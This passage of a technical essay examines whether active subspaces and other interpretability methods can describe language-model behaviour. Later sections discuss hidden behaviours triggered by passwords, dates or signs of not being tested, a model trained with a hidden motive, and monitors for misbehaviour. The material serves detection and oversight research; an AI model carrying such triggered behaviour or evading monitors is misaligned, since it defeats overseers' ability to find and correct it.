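A second test used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with one token replaced to introduce a syntax error. The prompts asked whether the code would compile. The replacement changed the correct answer, but most of the models' answers stayed the same. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer for 21% of the functions, and phi-4 for none.

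The code test fits the theorem, but a simpler explanation is that the models were bad at finding syntax errors. Larger models in the same family changed their answers more often. The 21% result also shows that a single token can decide the answer in a prompt of practical length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no value for δ. If δ were 0.0001 for some model and ε, the theorem would not cover one-token changes in prompts shorter than 10,000 tokens.

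The theorem also doesn't conflict with the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found. It requires the last token to be the same in both prompts, but their example prompts differed in that token, and they replaced the activation at that position directly. The theorem does rule out a model that stays equally sensitive to each earlier token however long the prompt becomes. It concerns a single next-token distribution. Pasten and colleagues note that it covers a fixed number of steps of written reasoning, but not reasoning whose length grows with the prompt, so the effect of a small change could still grow over a long answer.

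### Choosing a smooth quantity of interest

The simplest way to remove the jump caused by picking the top token is to study a score instead of the token itself. For two candidate answers, the score can be the difference between their logits, which is smooth even though the choice between the answers is a step function of it.

The log-probability of an answer also works, but, like the loss of an image classifier, it has almost no gradient when the model is confident, even if a small step in some direction would change the answer. The difference between the logits doesn't flatten out this way.

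Researchers have tested this repair on language models, one prompt at a time. Liu and colleagues, for instance, scored tokens with a sensitivity matrix weighted by effects on the probabilities. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix to measure which changes to the residual stream affect the next-token distribution and to decide which tokens a model can drop. Neither method removes the plateaus, because the logits themselves have them.

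For a longer answer, one can fix the text and sum the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum is smooth, but it measures only the probability of that exact wording. If a different prompt led the model to give the same answer in other words, the model's behaviour would appear to have changed.

### Averaging over outputs or over noise

To cover all wordings, a researcher can sample many answers from the model, score each one, and study the average score. The exact average is a smooth function of the embeddings because the probability of each answer is smooth. Its gradient is the average of each answer's score times the gradient of that answer's log-probability.

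Noise makes this difficult. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of correct answers takes about 20,000 samples for each of the two prompts, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Noise also biases the sensitivity matrix C. Errors in the gradient cancel in a plain average, but C multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, so the errors are squared and add spurious directions. One remedy is to multiply one estimate of the gradient at each prompt by the transpose of a second, independent estimate. Nobody appears to have estimated an active subspace for a language model from sampled answers in this way.

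Averaging the output over noise in the input can turn a step into a slope with a nonzero gradient. In the example with step(x₁), averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in x₁ raises the eigenvalue for x₁ from 0 to about 0.47, compared with 0.01 for x₂. Because the slope is now substantial over a wide range of inputs, a small sample is enough to estimate the eigenvalue. But the eigenvalue depends on how much noise the researcher chooses to add, and a standard deviation of 0.1 would triple it.

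Islam and colleagues successfully used input noise on a language model, but their noise had a size of about 10⁻⁹ and was used to cancel rounding errors. Noise would have to be far larger to cross the edges of plateaus, and it would then produce many activations that never occur naturally. The later layers may handle these differently, as they did with the Gaussian activations in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments.

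### Using differences between real prompts

Another option is to replace slopes with differences between distant inputs. In the step example, we can redraw x₁ at random, keep x₂ fixed and square the change in f. The average is 0.5. Doing the same for x₂ gives 0.0067, so the differences correctly attribute about 99% of the total to x₁. (Dividing each difference by the distance between the inputs, as for a slope, would spoil this. The mean square for x₁ would then be infinite, because of pairs that lie just on either side of the step.)

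*The Global Active Subspace Method* (2023) builds a subspace from expected finite differences and reports better accuracy than ordinary active subspaces when the function is noisy or not smooth. Wycoff's surrogates also learn from differences in output. They worked fairly well on a simulation of refugee movements, whose output is a sum of discrete choices. In five of six crises, keeping only the surrogate's active directions gave better predictions than the alternatives, including a gradient-free method.

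Comparing two prompts to a language model gives only one number for one direction, whereas one backward pass gives a whole gradient. The prompts also usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference caused the change in output. Redrawing some coordinates and keeping the rest would separate the causes, but it makes unnatural inputs. When Finlayson and colleagues shuffled every coordinate independently among natural activations, many layers shortened the resulting vectors, whereas they lengthen natural ones.

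Some experiments on language models already use differences between real prompts. Janiak and colleagues interpolated between real prompts, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built their concept directions from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". But these studies start with a pair of prompts or a concept and measure its effect. No published test seems to build a sensitivity matrix from such differences and check whether its leading directions predict the output on new prompts.

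### Separate subspaces and curved coordinates

If different kinds of prompt lie on different plateaus, one could sort the prompts into clusters and find an active subspace for each. In the step example, splitting the inputs at x₁ = 0 gives two clusters, and within each, f is a constant plus 0.1x₂. Each cluster's active subspace correctly contains only x₂, but this leaves out the difference between the two constants, which causes 99% of the variance. A useful description would therefore also need the typical output of each cluster and a rule for assigning new prompts to clusters, and with thousands of clusters it would no longer be short.

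The closest work on language models is *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which describes the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a collection of regions, each with its own few directions of variation. It fits each description to 100 million activations. Gemma's regions mostly correspond to particular tokens, and Llama's to broader themes. But the method is a local version of principal component analysis, since it models how activations vary and not how the output responds. One could compute gradients within each region to find its active subspace, but this remains untested.

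Curved coordinates are the least promising way to handle jumps. *Kernel-based active subspaces with application to computational fluid dynamics parametric problems* (2020) extends the method to nonlinear coordinates and applies it to airflow past a wing section. Such coordinates help with smooth functions like ½‖x‖², but not with the step, because the gradients are still (0, 0.1) at every sampled input and no curve fitted to them can recover x₁. No one appears to have tested kernel-based active subspaces on a language model either.

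## Tests of what the input-output map leaves out about internal mechanisms

Jumps and plateaus make the sensitivity matrix C hard to estimate, but even an exact C would not distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps. C depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so both networks have the same C and the same active subspace.

Because x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), two networks can compute the same function in different ways. One squares both inputs and subtracts the second square from the first, while the other multiplies the sum of the inputs by their difference. For the inputs 3 and 3, the hidden values are 9 and 9 in the first network, and 6 and 0 in the second. Both networks have the gradient (2x₁, −2x₂), so with independent standard Gaussian inputs, C is 4 times the identity matrix for each.

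No test of the outputs could tell these networks apart, but inspecting their hidden values does so immediately. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measures how much recording is needed when the sensor is noisy. It compares a recurrent network of four units with a feed-forward chain that produces the same outputs. If a sensor with a 10% error rate records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials. Partial recordings can also fail to distinguish networks. In some networks with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those units' fidelities, so fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 cannot be distinguished from 0.64 and 0.5.

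Some differences inside a network don't matter, and a good description should ignore them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that two particular weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other therefore changes the weights but not what the head does. C ignores this change, but it also ignores the difference between the two algorithms for x₁² − x₂².

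### Applying the method between layers

C can also be computed at the hidden layer, where it distinguishes the two networks even though C at the inputs does not. In the first network, the output is one hidden value minus the other, so the gradient is always (1, −1) and there is one active direction. In the second, the output is the product of the hidden values' sum and difference. Its gradient varies with the input, and C is 2 times the identity matrix, with two equally active directions.

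The original argument still applies at a smaller scale, since C at a hidden layer depends only on the function from that layer onward. But there are fewer ways to compute one layer from the previous one than to compute a network's output from its input. Cui and colleagues had computed active subspaces at hidden layers of VGG-19, using only the final loss. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead uses the map from each layer to the next. Its method finds new axes for a layer's activations in two steps.

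1. **Whitening.** Collect the layer's activations over a data set, subtract their mean and rotate them onto their principal components. Drop the components with almost no variance, and rescale the others so that each has variance 1.
2. **Rotation.** Compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next for every data point, stack all these Jacobians into one tall matrix, and find its right singular vectors. Drop those with singular values near zero. Rotate the activations onto the others, and multiply each coordinate by its singular value.

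The second step amounts to computing an active subspace. If S is the tall matrix, SᵀS is the sum of JᵀJ over the data, so the right singular vectors of S are the eigenvectors of E[JᵀJ]. Whitening the activations first is equivalent to using Σ^½CΣ^½ and makes the result independent of their units.

The procedure works backwards from the last layer, so when it reaches a given layer, it has already scaled the next layer's coordinates by their importance. A direction therefore gets a large singular value only if it affects something that later layers use. Bushnaq and colleagues got similar results when they rotated each layer using the Jacobian of the final layer instead of the next one, a method closer to an ordinary active subspace.

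They then drew a graph with the new directions as nodes. To measure how strongly one direction influences another, they multiplied the first direction's activation by the average slope of the second with respect to the first, as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. They took the root mean square of the results over the data, because positive and negative values would cancel in a plain average. If the directions matched the network's real working parts, most of the connections would be unnecessary, and the graph might split into separate modules.

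### From modular addition to GPT-2

The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so each direction in a good set would contain one frequency. The new directions were better than principal components at leaving out activity that doesn't affect the output. Across the five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant principal components but only 3 irrelevant directions in the new basis.

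These directions were not clearly better than principal components at isolating frequencies. Among the ten leading directions of each layer, both methods had the same number that consisted almost entirely of one wave in three networks. Principal components did slightly better in the fourth (16 against 14) and much worse in the fifth (5 against 13). This may be partly because two frequencies that matter equally have equal eigenvalues, so any rotated mixture of their directions is as good an eigenvector as the originals. The graph for the simplest network separated into modules that mostly matched its frequencies, but the researchers had picked that network as their best example and adjusted a setting for it. They concluded that their search for modules did not work reliably.

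The second test went better. It used five fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was only about 47%, compared with 41% for logistic regression on the pixels. In every layer of all five networks, the new directions needed fewer connections than principal components to preserve this accuracy. One direction in each layer was almost solely responsible for separating animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. The direction in the last layer separated animals from vehicles nearly as well as the network's own output, scoring 0.932 against 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

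Whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. The researchers tested this by replacing each image's coordinate with the average for its true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. If the direction had an important second function, overwriting the coordinate should have lowered accuracy.

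The size of the gain also fits their interpretation. The network placed 88.2% of images in the right category. If the correction moved all the other images into the right category, and the network then classified them within it as accurately as the rest, accuracy would rise from 47.6% to 47.6%/0.882, or about 54.0%. The test uses the true labels, so it doesn't provide a better classifier, but it is good evidence about what one direction does.

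In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One marked the first token, one rose steadily along the text, and two rose and fell in waves. These directions are easy to understand but not much of a discovery, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token's embedding. Principal component analysis gave nearly the same directions.

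The remaining directions were hard to interpret with either method. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also to text that did not fit this pattern. Another responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but neither hawks nor graphics cards explained its moderate activations. The researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections with either set of directions while raising the loss by less than 0.1. The new directions allowed slightly more removals in some layers, but the graph showed no modules. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that even an improvement from 80% to 90% would not have been enough for their purposes.

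### More features than dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that one of their assumptions, that a layer has no more features than dimensions, was wrong for language models. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular. The features interfere with one another, but the interference stays small if only a few are active at a time. A symmetric matrix such as C can always be described by perpendicular eigenvectors, only one per dimension, so they fit such a layer badly.

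Two features are enough to show the problem. Suppose the next layer responds equally to the features (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), which are 45 degrees apart. Adding their contributions gives

C = [1, 0; 0, 0] + [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5].

The eigenvalues are about 1.707 and 0.293. The leading eigenvector lies at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the features, and the second lies at 112.5 degrees, so neither matches a feature. The leading direction accounts for 85% of the eigenvalue total, so a researcher might report one major feature and one minor one.

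More data would not help, because a layer with two perpendicular features at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, and mean squared slopes of 1.707 and 0.293, has exactly the same C. With three equal features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, C is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector.

The active subspace is still correct in these examples because the features span the plane, but it is a mistake to treat its axes as the features. If a layer of 2,304 dimensions holds tens of thousands of features, they probably span the whole layer, so even a correct subspace is uninformative.

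Whitening can help when there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose two-dimensional activations are the sum of two independent features at 45 degrees, each with variance 1, and the next layer uses the amount of each. Whitening makes the two feature directions perpendicular, and if one feature matters more than the other, the rotation finds both. But two dimensions have only two perpendicular axes, so no whitening can give each of three features its own axis.

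Some researchers now doubt that superposition is the main reason networks look tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that flaws in the architecture and weak tools explain the best-known early examples of tangling in image models. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, fit short descriptions, and fire predictably.

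This view is encouraging for interpretability, but it doesn't support using C's eigenvectors to find the clean units. The neurons it concerns are in the feed-forward layers, where C's eigenvectors would generally be mixtures of neurons, and so further from the clean units than the neurons themselves. The residual stream again has too few dimensions. In a typical small transformer, 3,072 neurons per layer read from a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the directions they respond to can't all be perpendicular.

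### From activations to weights

Several of the Apollo researchers then moved from activations to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) proposed treating all of a network's weights as one long vector and splitting it into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Two networks that compute the same function with different weights can have different components, and C leaves out this difference.

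The first version used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) instead trains a second network to predict which of the original network's components are unnecessary, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of those components. This measures the effect of a large change instead of estimating it from gradients, which also avoids some of the problems gradients have on plateaus.

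Removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant components is a lenient check, because it might miss a combination whose removal does matter. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and penalised the decomposition for that damage during training. They split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-one components, each of which responds to a single input direction and writes along a single output direction. There can be more components than dimensions, so superposition is no obstacle in principle.

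About 10,000 pieces were used in total, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Many had recognisable roles. In one attention layer, two pieces together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing the relevant weights by hand. An eigenvector of C could identify a direction to which the output is sensitive, but not which weights to edit.

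The decomposition is far from complete. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. Keeping only the pieces marked as important for each token raised the loss to 2.94, about what the model had reached after 12% of its training. Another test searched for the most damaging ways to remove the pieces marked as unimportant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, whereas a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would diverge by at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard complete robustness as desirable, but these results show that some pieces marked as unimportant matter a great deal in combination.

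### A condition that is rarely met

The networks that people most want to understand may behave differently in rare circumstances. Take a function of three independent standard Gaussian inputs:

f = x₁ + x₃ when x₂ exceeds 3, and f = x₁ otherwise.

The condition holds with probability 0.00135. The gradient is (1, 0, 1) when it holds and (1, 0, 0) when it doesn't, so the mean squared slopes are 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.00135 for x₃. These are very close to the eigenvalues of C. Any rule that keeps 95% or 99% of the total would discard x₃. The input that switches the behaviour on, x₂, doesn't appear in C because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

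A researcher might not see x₃ either. A sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 26% chance (0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none that meet the condition. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 2,200 inputs. If the condition held for one input in a million, the same chance would require about three million.

C is correct here as an average, since discarding x₃ loses only 0.13% of the variance of f. But when the condition holds, x₁ explains only half of the variance, so the description fails in exactly the case where someone might need it. C weights a behaviour by how often it occurs and by the square of its slope, but not by how much harm it could do. The coefficient of x₃ would have to be about 27 for x₃ to rank equally with x₁.

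The remedies for the step function help less here. Replacing the jump with a sigmoid of width 0.01 raises the eigenvalue for x₂ to about 0.074, but most of this comes from the roughly one input in 5,600 that lies within 0.02 of the threshold. If we use differences instead of slopes, redrawing x₂ gives an average squared change of only 0.0027, compared with 2 for x₁, so the trigger still contributes far less than ordinary behaviour.

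The method does much better if the researcher already knows the condition. Restricted to inputs with x₂ above 3, f has a single active direction that weights x₁ and x₃ equally. Comparing it with the active direction for ordinary inputs shows that x₃ now affects the output. But f still has no slope in x₂, so the comparison can't show what caused the change.

For a language model, the condition might be a password in the prompt, a certain date, or signs that the model is no longer being tested. An active subspace might help analyse such a behaviour once someone has found prompts that produce it, but it is poorly suited to finding those prompts. Low sensitivity on a sample of ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Developers have the same worry about much broader testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some misalignment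 that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Looking inside the network doesn't automatically solve this, since most interpretability tools also depend on a data set. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern about the Goodfire neuron results. Weight decomposition has one advantage, because the weights that implement a rare behaviour are present even when the behaviour is dormant. But if the training text never triggers the behaviour, nothing forces the method to give it a component. Its weights could end up in the uninterpreted remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

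### Methods aimed at mechanism

Other methods examine the network's internals, and each recovers some of what C leaves out. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes features, which describe the contents of an activation, from circuits, which describe how components at different layers interact to produce a behaviour. Circuits therefore come closer to describing a mechanism.

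Sparse autoencoders find features, and their dictionaries can have far more directions than the layer has dimensions. They avoid the 45-degree problem because their directions don't have to be perpendicular. However, the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features are "boring", tracking syntax or specific tokens. One remedy was to average the activations over each turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for features trained without averaging.

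Circuit tracing connects features or components into a graph of causes and effects. A common version replaces the feed-forward layers with *transcoders*, simpler functions trained to imitate them, and traces effects through these. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) object that transcoders have a different form from the original layers, which makes it hard to relate the graph to the actual weights or to predict what the network would do on a different kind of text.

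Circuits may also not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An exhaustive search found many different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one. The field's strict causal tests did not single out one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings that suggest the problem persists in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

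An active subspace has an advantage here. For a given function, distribution and set of units, C is unique, and so is the leading subspace wherever there is a gap in the eigenvalues, so two researchers with enough data would agree on it. But this subspace describes the function, and the XOR results suggest that an equally definite description of the mechanism may not exist.

The newest approach translates activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another copy to try to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

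The descriptions allow tests that an eigenvector doesn't. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

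The method has also helped to explain behaviour that depended on context. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The researchers started with transcripts that already contained the behaviour, so the case doesn't show that the method can find a rare trigger unaided.

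A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with access to the descriptions identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, even without the training data that had produced it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The descriptions clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in most attempts, even though the motive affected dozens of behaviours and so was not especially well hidden.

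Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be false. Some mention phrases that don't occur in the text, which is easy to check, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Describing each activation also takes hundreds of tokens, which is too many to do for every token of a long transcript. Even a description that reconstructs an activation perfectly would cover what the activation contains, but not necessarily how the network computed it or what later layers do with it.

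Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly make AI safer. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had long been to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now gives priority to research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

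Part of the reason is that a complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult. Another reason is urgency, because newer Claude models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Lindsey considers translating activations into text more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet think them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
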